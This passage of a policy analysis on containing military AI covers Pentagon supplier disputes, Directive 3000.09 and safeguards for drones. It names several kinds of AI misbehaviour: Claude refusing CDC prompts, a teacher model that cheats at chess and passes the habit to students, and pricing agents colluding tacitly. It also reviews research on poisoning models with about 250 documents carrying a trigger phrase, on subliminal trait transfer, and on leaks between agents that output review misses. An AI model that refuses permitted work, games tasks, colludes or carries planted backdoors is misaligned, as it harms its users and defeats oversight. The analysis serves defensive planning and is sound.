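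The order also requires the Secretary of War and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. This requirement extends to subcontractors. An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two of the President's advisers within 30 days. This process is more orderly than a post on social media, but a supplier that discovers a problem with its model may still hesitate to raise it.

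NSPM-11 does more for testing. It calls for a test range for national security AI, which depends on funding from Congress. The range could test models in realistic conditions and in combination with other systems, where testing with a list of prompts is least informative. The standard test methods were due by October 3 and were to be published "where appropriate". Agencies may keep the most useful parts secret, with good reason, because publishing a test helps anyone who wants to train a model to pass it.

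The clause on exchanges of data and models between enclaves, which has the same deadline, works against isolation. With such an exchange, agencies would not each have to import and test the same model, and one that found a fault could quickly warn the others. But a bad model would also spread quickly, as would any secrets an agency had trained into its version. Fixing a fault would mean finding and replacing every copy, which would require the kind of inventory the Pentagon lacked in 2008.

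The public text contains little about what happens after such a fault. It defines "AI incident response", which includes recovery from data spills and unintentional failures, but does not use the term elsewhere. The classified annex may use it.

### Whether the maker should keep a hand on it

A commander has good reason to refuse a tool that its supplier can take away. Staff build their routines around a model and forget the older methods. Replacing Claude took more than six months, even though Anthropic kept supplying it and had offered to help with the move. If the supplier had cut off access overnight, the units that relied on Claude would have been in serious trouble. Suppliers also answer to shareholders, foreign customers and their own staff, while a commander answers through a chain of command to an elected president. Amodei accepted part of this when he wrote that the department,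 "not private companies, makes military decisions".

But cutting off the maker removes a check that little else replaces. Anthropic learned of its model's possible role in the Venezuela operation through a contractor, not technical access, and Michael cited its question about that role as one of his reasons for calling the company a threat. A supplier that can't see how its model is used, isn't allowed to limit that use by contract and has watched a competitor lose business for asking about it probably won't ask. The remaining checks are lawyers, inspectors and officers inside the government, who may do the job well, though hardly anyone outside could tell whether they do.

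Isolation also makes models harder to fix. When Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control, Anthropic found out and worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. If the same happened in an enclave, the company would not learn of it until someone wrote a report that was safe to take out of the enclave. The department can fine-tune a model or put other software around it, but only the maker has the original training data and the experience of how that model tends to fail. The risk scores on Claude Gov are of limited use unless someone in the department reads them, and it is unclear from Lin's account whether anyone does.

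These needs are easier to reconcile than the litigation suggests, at least on continuity. A contract could let the government keep running the installed version for a year or two after any break, and require the supplier to give notice before it stops providing new versions. Cleared company staff could investigate faults inside the enclave without the power to change the system themselves. These terms would address the commander's fear of a sudden switch-off, which isolation already largely addresses. They would not settle who decides what the model is used for, which was the real dispute between Hegseth and Amodei.

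The restrictions on government systems hamper the people who use them. The official who told Vincent about working far faster at home than on government systems was paying privately for Claude. On GenAI.mil, the official couldn't connect other programs to the models or use the models inside an email inbox. Michael described the classified side more favourably, saying that Maven's users there preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster than either. He was defending his own decision, but both accounts could be true, since they concern different systems.

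The official didn't say whether the work at home was government work. If staff start taking government work home, the department will have the flash-drive problem again, with people carrying data out of a slow system because a faster one is available.

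## Contaminated training data and inherited traits

By the summer of 2026, the government's main argument against Anthropic was that the company might poison an update to Claude. An outsider could do the same without the company's knowledge. AI companies train their models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and increasingly on text that other models have written. If somebody plants a behaviour in that material, the supplier may sign the finished model and the government may install it, both in good faith.

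### About 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, to poison it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in the largest such experiment up to then. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI).

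The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. Each document contained some ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to plant a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger), so that the model would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text, the researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

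The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the extra clean text did not dilute their effect.

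If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, larger models would be safer because few people could plant enough text. The 13-billion-weight model would require about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study, compared with about 7,000 for the smallest model. If 250 documents are enough for both, the larger model is no safer. Its size may even help the attacker, since collecting more of the web means collecting from more places where somebody could plant a page.

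The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the stage an armed force is most likely to carry out itself. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more documents. The models were small compared with those now on classified networks. In a separate test with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The team didn't check whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later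 found that a planted behaviour can survive those stages when their training data is clean, and that ordinary capability tests did not reveal it.

It is also unclear how widely the constant number holds. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a company's web crawler and quality filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduced a way to measure how much planted content gets through those steps and, as its title indicates, concluded that such content can reach the training data.

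### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Someone who came across one of those 250 documents would see that it was strange, but a person could read all the training data in a case of subliminal learning and find nothing wrong with it. In subliminal learning, a "student" model trains on data produced by a "teacher" model and picks up a trait of the teacher's, even though the data has nothing to do with that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026.

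The main experiment is simple enough that van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, could repeat it on models that anyone can download:

1. Instruct a model to love a particular animal, such as pandas. This is the teacher.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers, 30,000 times.
3. Discard any answer that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
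4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those lists.
5. Fine-tune a second copy, the control, on numbers from the model without the instruction.
6. Ask both copies to name their favourite animal.

The student tended to name the teacher's animal more often than the control did. The effect was larger for politicians. When the teacher was told to love Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen, a Chinese model, named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

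The results were uneven. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on the numbers meant to promote them, and a model from the French company Mistral showed almost no effect for any trait. Nobody knows why the Mistral model is different, and an armed force would have good reason to find out when choosing a base model.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version assumes that fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait by adding a small change, *d*, to the shared weights. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. A training step that shrinks the squared difference moves the student's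 weights in the direction *JᵀJd*. The overlap (dot product) between that direction and *d* is the squared length of *Jd*, which can't be negative. So when the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its weights either move towards the teacher's or don't move, and it tends to acquire whatever else *d* contains. The same change would have no particular meaning in a model with different starting weights.

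Research in 2026 has challenged both the strength of the effect and the role of the shared starting point. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when it had no instructions, compared with 9% before training.

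If they were right, an agency could avoid the problem by not using LoRA. But that would be risky to rely on, because Tang and colleagues got the effect while training all the weights of a small model.

Transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student share a base model. In the original work, a preference did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model. Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects in tens of thousands of training runs on very small models, most with 160 million weights. They counted how many students named the target animal more readily than every control did, and measured how much their probability of naming it rose.

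| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and from different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

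Using an unrelated model therefore greatly reduces the risk without removing it. The typical rise between unrelated models was tiny, but one student in the "neither" group rose by 61 points. Models this small are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial system. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models and found that hidden preferences could cross between model families and survive data filtering. The strength of the effect depended on the percentage of affected data, not the number of examples.

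*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested whether traits more serious than a fondness for pandas can pass this way, using teacher and student models with the same base. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. The students always showed the traits more weakly than their teachers, but a targeting model that cheated in even a small fraction of cases would be dangerous.

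### How contamination gets past an air gap

A poisoned web page corrupts a model during training, months before the model reaches a classified network. Staff who later carry the weights across the air gap cannot search them for the page, because only its effect remains, somewhere among billions of parameters.

Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs, can happen entirely inside an air-gapped network. Suppose an agency tunes a commercial model to forecast supply needs on its Secret network. The model works well, so the agency has it write thousands of practice problems about fuel arithmetic and uses them to train a second model, from the same base, that ranks targets. Both models have passed their tests. If the forecasting model has learned to tell its users what they want to hear, the targeting model may learn this from the practice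 problems too.

The checks made when practice problems move from one network to another wouldn't catch this either. The usual transfer procedure lets lists of numbers through most readily, because software can check every field and human review can be skipped. The experiments used this kind of data, which contains no forbidden words to remove. The exchanges of data and models that NSPM-11 calls for would give such material many more routes between enclaves.

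This danger arises only in training, however. A model with fixed weights can be misled by another model's report, but it doesn't inherit the other model's traits by reading it. The arrangement Microsoft described in 2024, in which a model reads secret files without learning from them, therefore protects against inherited traits as well as leaks. An agency loses that protection when it starts training models inside the enclave.

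### Training on classified data

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan for companies to bring copies of their models to data centres accredited for classified work and train them there on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials intended to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. Earlier contracts had allowed this kind of training only for older image-recognition models.

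Adapting commercial models for military users is already routine. Vincent describes the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that joined GenAI.mil in August as "government-tuned". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* that the platform is open to three million military and civilian workers.

Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of documents about the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. All four agreements have an "information sharing" clause that provides for a two-way exchange of data. For containment, it matters a great deal whether such a clause could allow anything derived from classified training to return to a company.

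Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that, in a second set of documents, the department asked OpenAI for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract didn't contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then asked Biddle hours later to disregard the confirmation. Whichever account is right, training a model to refuse less could affect much more than the requests the department had in mind. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiment, Qwen discussed politicians in general more readily after training on numbers from a teacher model that expressed love for one of them, although nobody had set out to change that.

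### How a secret could leave through a model

The most likely data spill could happen without an intruder, if a single model were tuned on reports from every region and shared across the Defense Department. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* summarises a warning about this kind of leak from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. He thought the information was unlikely to become public, because the models would be separate military versions, but that people inside the department could see things they weren't cleared for.

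Tuning a separate copy for each group of users would prevent this, but staff would have to tune and test every copy again whenever the supplier released a new version.

The subliminal learning experiments point to a stranger possibility, in which knowledge leaves through outputs that contain no secrets.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a student model could learn a mathematical function from a teacher model's filtered text. They created an arbitrary function by filling a small neural network with random numbers, so it could not have appeared in any model's web training data. The teacher learned the function from 50,000 examples, then wrote 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers to general questions. The researchers removed all digits and any words related to the task from this text. A student trained on it explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for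 the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to real examples.

That result depended on giving the student both the teacher's text and, for each word, the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely choices. A student trained on the text alone learned the right answer format but nothing useful about the function. An agency should therefore treat a classified model's probabilities as classified and never export them, even when the text is harmless.

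Text alone passed on a skill that the student already partly had. A teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 60%. Commercial models already know a lot about military matters, so a supplier might sharpen that knowledge by training them on a classified model's unclassified writing, though this is speculative. The experiments transferred skills and habits, not the contents of a document, and nothing in them suggests that a student could recover an informant's name this way. But a reviewer checking the text for secrets would find none, and neither would the classification management software that the Pentagon is piloting, which Lawrence described.

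### Separate military models or adapted commercial ones

One response is to keep military and commercial models separate from the start. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues for this in *Mind the Gap*. The paper says that policymakers have worried too much about AI helping people to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and too little about the AI that armies already use for surveillance and targeting, such as Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used in Gaza. These systems depend on large amounts of personal data, which an enemy could steal and use. The paper argues that building them on commercial models would add vulnerabilities with no known remedy. It concludes that security requires separate military models, and that commercial models should also exclude personal data.

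Emil Michael argues for commercial models mainly on grounds of money and speed. In remarks published by George Washington University, he said that four companies were investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in research, chips and data centres. No defence ministry is likely to match that, and one that tried might get a model well behind what its enemies could buy.

Separation would also require undoing a lot of existing practice. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) found that many AI weapons and command systems rely on models and tools from civilian research. They also worry about armed forces drawing civilian researchers into secret work. A large programme to build military models from scratch would probably accelerate this.

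The evidence on inherited traits supports AI Now's conclusion, though for a reason its argument doesn't rely on. A trait or a secret is much less likely to pass between military and commercial models through ordinary-looking data if they are built on unrelated base models. A military model adapted from a commercial one shares its base, and subliminal learning works best between models with a shared base.

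The evidence on poisoning is much less favourable to separation. A military model would still need an enormous amount of text. Even the 13-billion-weight model in the 2025 study read the equivalent of about 155 million documents, which would take one person almost 300 years at a document a minute without sleep. Armed forces would probably take most of their text from the web, which would contain the same 250 planted pages. They could train a smaller model on carefully chosen text, but it would be less capable. A separate model might not solve the problem of personal data either, because an army that trained it on intercepted messages would create the same target for thieves.

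Complete separation therefore seems to require a lot for only partial protection, at least for general office and planning work. It makes more sense for a narrow system that helps to select targets, because a small model trained on known data might be good enough and a hidden trait could get people killed. For everything else, the more practical aim is to make sure someone knows whenever one model is trained on another's output.

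### What a protocol could require

A protocol could start by requiring a provenance record for every model, listing each item of training data with its origin, date, digital fingerprint and anyone who altered it. If a website later turned out to be hostile, staff could find every model that had learned from it. The record would not identify a poisoned page that nobody suspected, and a commercial supplier might refuse to reveal what it trained on. The record should also name every model that wrote or graded any of the data. In one increasingly common form of training, the student model writes the text and the teacher model only scores it, and Tang and colleagues found that preferences pass between models this way as well. A record that listed only the text would leave out the teacher.

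Programmes that are supposed to be independent could be required to use different base models. This would greatly weaken subliminal transfer, but the results for unrelated models show that some would remain. Two base models can also have been trained on the same poisoned web pages. Models with different brand names can share an origin, so the rule would work only if suppliers disclosed which models theirs were derived from.

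Banning training on another programme's unreviewed outputs would address the case of the two models on the Secret network. Reviewing the outputs by reading them would be almost useless. A better method is to copy the design of the experiments by training one student on the other programme's data and a control on similar data from the unmodified base model, then comparing how the two behave. This roughly doubles the amount of training and finds only differences that the testers think to look for. In Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment, for example, testers who left out the usual instructions would have missed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which extends the research beyond language models, describes a method that might supplement this test. It identifies inherited traits directly from the changes that LoRA makes to a student, without access to the training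 data. That could suit an inspector inside an enclave who isn't cleared to read everything the model learned from.

Finally, the protocol could require a clean copy of each model, saved before any local training and stored offline with its fingerprint. If a tuned version misbehaved or revealed a secret, staff could withdraw it and go back to the saved copy the same day, without first working out what went wrong. Storing the copy would cost little, since a model with a trillion weights fits on a few hard drives. But if web data had poisoned the base model during the supplier's original training, the saved copy would have the same fault. Withdrawing a model also wouldn't fix any others that had already trained on its outputs. Staff would have to trace those through the provenance records and roll them back as well.

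## Autonomous weapons and coordination between AI systems

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new US military headquarters for drones and other robotic weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its purpose is to get such systems into use quickly across all the armed forces, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth said the war in Ukraine showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", and he wants operators and engineers to change the weapons together as they learn. The command is to have "service-like authorities", presumably some of the Army's and Navy's powers to buy equipment and build up forces. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service will also set up its own component.

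The command still needs legislation from Congress. In the meantime, a team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. The team's two leaders issued a one-page memo on November 30, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They ordered guidance for the forces and new career fields for robotics by December 4, talks with Congress by December 31 and the nomination of a commander by January 7. The command should start work by October 1, 2027. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. None of the milestones Vincent reported concerns testing or limits on what the weapons may do, though other documents might well cover those, since the memo is only a one-page schedule.

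Drones in a group have to share data because each one sees only part of the battlefield. Suppose eight drones attack eight radar vehicles, each drone picks a vehicle at random without communicating with the others, and every drone hits its target. Each vehicle then has a (7/8)⁸, or about 34%, chance of escaping, so the group hits about five vehicles on average. If each drone transmits its choice to the others, the group can hit all eight. The drones also need one another's positions to avoid collisions, and they have to detect when one has been shot down so that another can take over its task.

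Isolating every drone from the others would defeat the purpose of using them as a group. Containment has to permit the coordination a commander has ordered and prevent any other. Cutting communication links stops systems from passing messages they should not, but they may still settle into joint behaviour without messages or fail together because they share a fault.

### Messages that should not pass

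A commander can list what drones may tell one another, such as position, remaining fuel, the area already searched and the number of the target each has chosen. Software can check every field of such a message, as it does for aircraft positions that cross into a classified network. Checking messages is much harder when language-model agents write to each other in ordinary prose.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private information leaks when AI agents work together. In the tests, a coordinating agent worked with several worker agents on a task. The researchers monitored seven routes by which data could move and concentrated on three: the final output, messages between agents and the agents' shared memory. Private data leaked at a rate of 68.8% in messages between agents, compared with 27.2% in final outputs. Checking only the final outputs would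 have missed 41.7% of the violations.

Such a leak can happen without anyone intending it. For example, an agent planning a supply route might ask a second agent to calculate a detour and paste in an informant's entire report about an ambush, when two map coordinates would have been enough. The officer who reviews the finished route would find nothing wrong because it contains no secrets, but the report would now be in the second agent's records, and that agent's users may not have clearance to read it.

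This makes the usual review point, where a person reads what leaves the system, less useful than it looks. Staff would also have to record and check the traffic inside the enclave, and give each agent only the data its task requires. Fixed message formats would help too, but they would limit language models more than drones, because much of the models' usefulness comes from communicating in free prose.

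### Joint behaviour without messages

The best evidence that AI systems can coordinate without communicating comes from economics. Competing sellers aren't allowed to agree on prices, but they can sometimes keep prices high by watching each other. Economists call this tacit collusion and worry that pricing software is good at it.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises a study of German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had merely been better at predicting demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained as well. The stations chose when to adopt, so this was not a true experiment, and something else could have changed in the towns where both did. Simulations exclude such outside changes. In them, programs that learn by trial and error end up charging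 more than competition would allow, even though researchers give each program only its own record of profits.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, pricing agents built on language models also colluded, in some cases sooner than the trial-and-error programs, and that rewording their instructions did not stop them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues, who tested whether such agents collude when nobody has told them to or wants them to.

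The sellers need no messages because each can punish the other. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week while both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 for one week, after which the other retaliates and both earn 4 a week from then on. Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on the seller's patience, which economists express as a discount factor, *d*, the value today of a unit of profit that arrives next week. Keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − *d*), and undercutting is worth 18 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*). High prices last if the first expression is at least as large as the second, which requires *d* ≥ 8/14, or about 0.57.

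For a seller with a discount factor of 0.9, keeping its price high is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 54, so it keeps its price high. For a seller with a discount factor of 0.5, the values are 20 and 22, so it undercuts. If the two compete, the less patient seller breaks the arrangement. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* uses a more general model and also finds that differences in patience make collusion harder to sustain. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites theory and laboratory experiments with people which show that a larger number of sellers has the same effect.

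The case closest to a military one is an experiment by Lin and colleagues, cited in *Institutional AI* (2026), in which language models divided up markets instead of fixing a price. The models ran firms that each decided how much of several goods to produce. They remembered earlier rounds but could not communicate directly, and each firm still came to specialise in different goods.

A similar division could appear between two groups of drones, one run by the Army's component of the new command and one by the Navy's. If each group's software is scored on destroying many targets and losing few drones, both might learn to leave the most heavily defended sector to the other. Nobody would have ordered this, and no message would mention it. It could happen even if the groups were on separate networks, since each would learn about the other from what happened on the battlefield.

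This can happen only if the software learns or remembers. If its weights are fixed and staff erase its memory after each mission, the drones have no history on which to base an understanding. But the Pentagon wants weapons that adapt quickly, so the most obvious safeguard conflicts with the command's main purpose. Commanders could instead check for the pattern by comparing where the drones went with where their orders would have sent them, much as a competition authority compares prices with costs.

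### Failing together

Common-cause failure matters most when an armed force uses one AI system to check another, because both may make the same mistake.

Suppose two models classify buildings in the same images as barracks or schools, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 of cases, or 0.25%. If the errors are correlated, the chance that both are wrong is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each model's error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%.

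| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Shared errors in 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | about 73 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | about 263 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of buildings that both models get wrong. At 0.5, the second model catches less than half of the first one's errors, whereas an independent model would catch 95%. To match an independent pair, two models with a correlation of 0.5 would each have to make about a tenth as many errors.

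Disconnecting the two models from each other would not change these figures. Building them on different base models might lower the correlation, though both would probably still get some images wrong, such as one of a building half hidden by smoke. An officer's review isn't fully independent either if she sees the models' answer before the image.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real figure will vary between pairs of models. An armed force can measure it by running both models on images with known answers and counting how many both get wrong. The test is cheap compared with a second model that adds little protection, but it covers only the kinds of image in the test set.

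In the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents gave models of every size the same backdoor, which shows how strong a common cause can be. If an army had used the largest model to check the smallest, a single phrase would have disabled both. But the models had the same developers and the same kind of training text, so the result doesn't show how often models from different companies share everyday errors. Models can also acquire a common fault later, through traits passed on in training data.

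Using different models takes more work, since staff must test and update each one. It could also make ordered coordination between the drones harder, because every model has to interpret the shared messages in the same way. It makes most sense to start with the checkers, because a second checker is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

### From simulated markets to drones

The leak rates in *AgentLeak* are a poor guide to what small drones would do. A drone that sends only fixed fields can't paste a report into its messages, and El Yagoubi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the coordinator and worker arrangement. Their results are much more relevant to the software that staff use to plan operations.

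Tacit collusion requires repeated interaction, and a drone on a half-hour flight may meet another group only once. The danger is greater in systems that run for months, such as software that allocates ammunition or decides where to point sensors. Collusion could also develop among drones through their updates. If engineers retrain two groups every week on the results of the previous week's missions, the groups in effect interact repeatedly, even though no single drone has any memory of earlier missions. It is hard to know whether this would happen in practice. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that even in commerce, companies started using language models to set prices too recently to produce much public data.

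The calculation of shared errors also applies in combat, since it depends only on the error rates and the correlation between errors. But that correlation may well be higher in combat than tests on ordinary images suggest. An enemy who finds a pattern of paint or netting that fools one model will use it everywhere, and every system built on that model will make the same mistake at the same time.

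### When the link is also the off switch

On a classified network, staff can disconnect a misbehaving model and physically reach the machine, but an order to stop a weapon in flight has to travel over a communications link. In a group of drones, other drones may relay that order, so cutting a drone off from its neighbours can also cut it off from its operator.

The enemy can also jam the link. A single jammer can defeat the whole attack if every drone is set to return home when it loses contact, or remove human supervision without stopping the attack if every drone is set to carry on. Armed forces are trying to avoid this choice by making communications harder to break. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) describes Marine Corps interest in networks that can work without a distant data centre. Such networks make an order to stop more likely to get through,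 but they also add connections between AI systems.

Some weapons already work without a communications link. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) includes the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian V2U among its examples. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, autonomous weapons are increasingly critical to the United States because it may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

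If a weapon may lose its link to its operator, its containment has to be built in before launch, as limits on where it may go, how long it may fight and what it may attack. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has half an hour of battery left could reach any point within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. Limiting it to a 5-kilometre radius would reduce that area to about 79 square kilometres. This limit works only if the drone can determine its position, and an enemy who can jam the link may also be able to send false navigation signals. A time limit is harder to defeat because an onboard clock needs no outside signal.

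### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out US policy on these weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile can be semi-autonomous even if nobody can recall it after launch.

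Under the 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications was not allowed to choose and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost communications, but its definitions preserve part of the effect. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and would generally need approval from senior officials.

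The main rule now covers all engagements, whether or not the link works. A weapon must complete its attack within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its link may carry on if it is still within those limits, but otherwise it must stop, because it can't get further input.

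The directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, and testing against adversaries who adapt. It lists jamming, false signals, decoys, degraded communications and infiltration of the supply chain among the possible causes of failure. The department must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting its objectives. The directive doesn't require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve "by never engaging targets".

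Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. With operator-supervised weapons, a subset of autonomous weapons, they must also be able to end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has failed. A remote operator can't do either of these things if the communications link is down. Containment then depends on the weapon detecting that it has reached its limits, which a weapon that is misreading its surroundings or receiving false data may be the least able to do.

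Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before use. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms take it outside its earlier approval. If engineers expect to change the software often, much will depend on who decides whether a change is large enough to require a new review.

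The directive is weaker on coordination between systems. It requires tests to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which could cover a group of drones that starts to behave in unplanned ways. But it doesn't cover unarmed platforms or software that isn't a weapon. A scouting drone that finds a target and a planning model that ranks it could both escape review, although an armed drone acting on their output might not. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would better fit the evidence on multi-agent systems, where many failures come from interactions between the parts.

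It would not resolve every case. In one of Tan's examples, a brigade sends a drone swarm to destroy a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The attack began as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that might have belonged to it. This is harder to settle without a communications link, because nobody can ask the brigade what it wants.

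### The overdue update

NSPM-11, the June order on AI in national security, gave the department 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive. By early December there was no public sign of a new version. The department may have issued one without publishing it, though the 2023 version was public. The department must also now review the directive every year.

Tan reads the rules as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, while War on the Rocks points out that they do not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Both can be right, since a weapon may be permissible without having been approved. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials did not discuss which weapons had gone through the review, so outsiders can't tell how often weapons are approved.

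In a June letter to the department, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US troops. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry, and that an allied country might respond by restricting US access to its bases or airspace. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official assigned to update the directive in 2022, was less worried. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that the drafters had written the current version to suit new technologies and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

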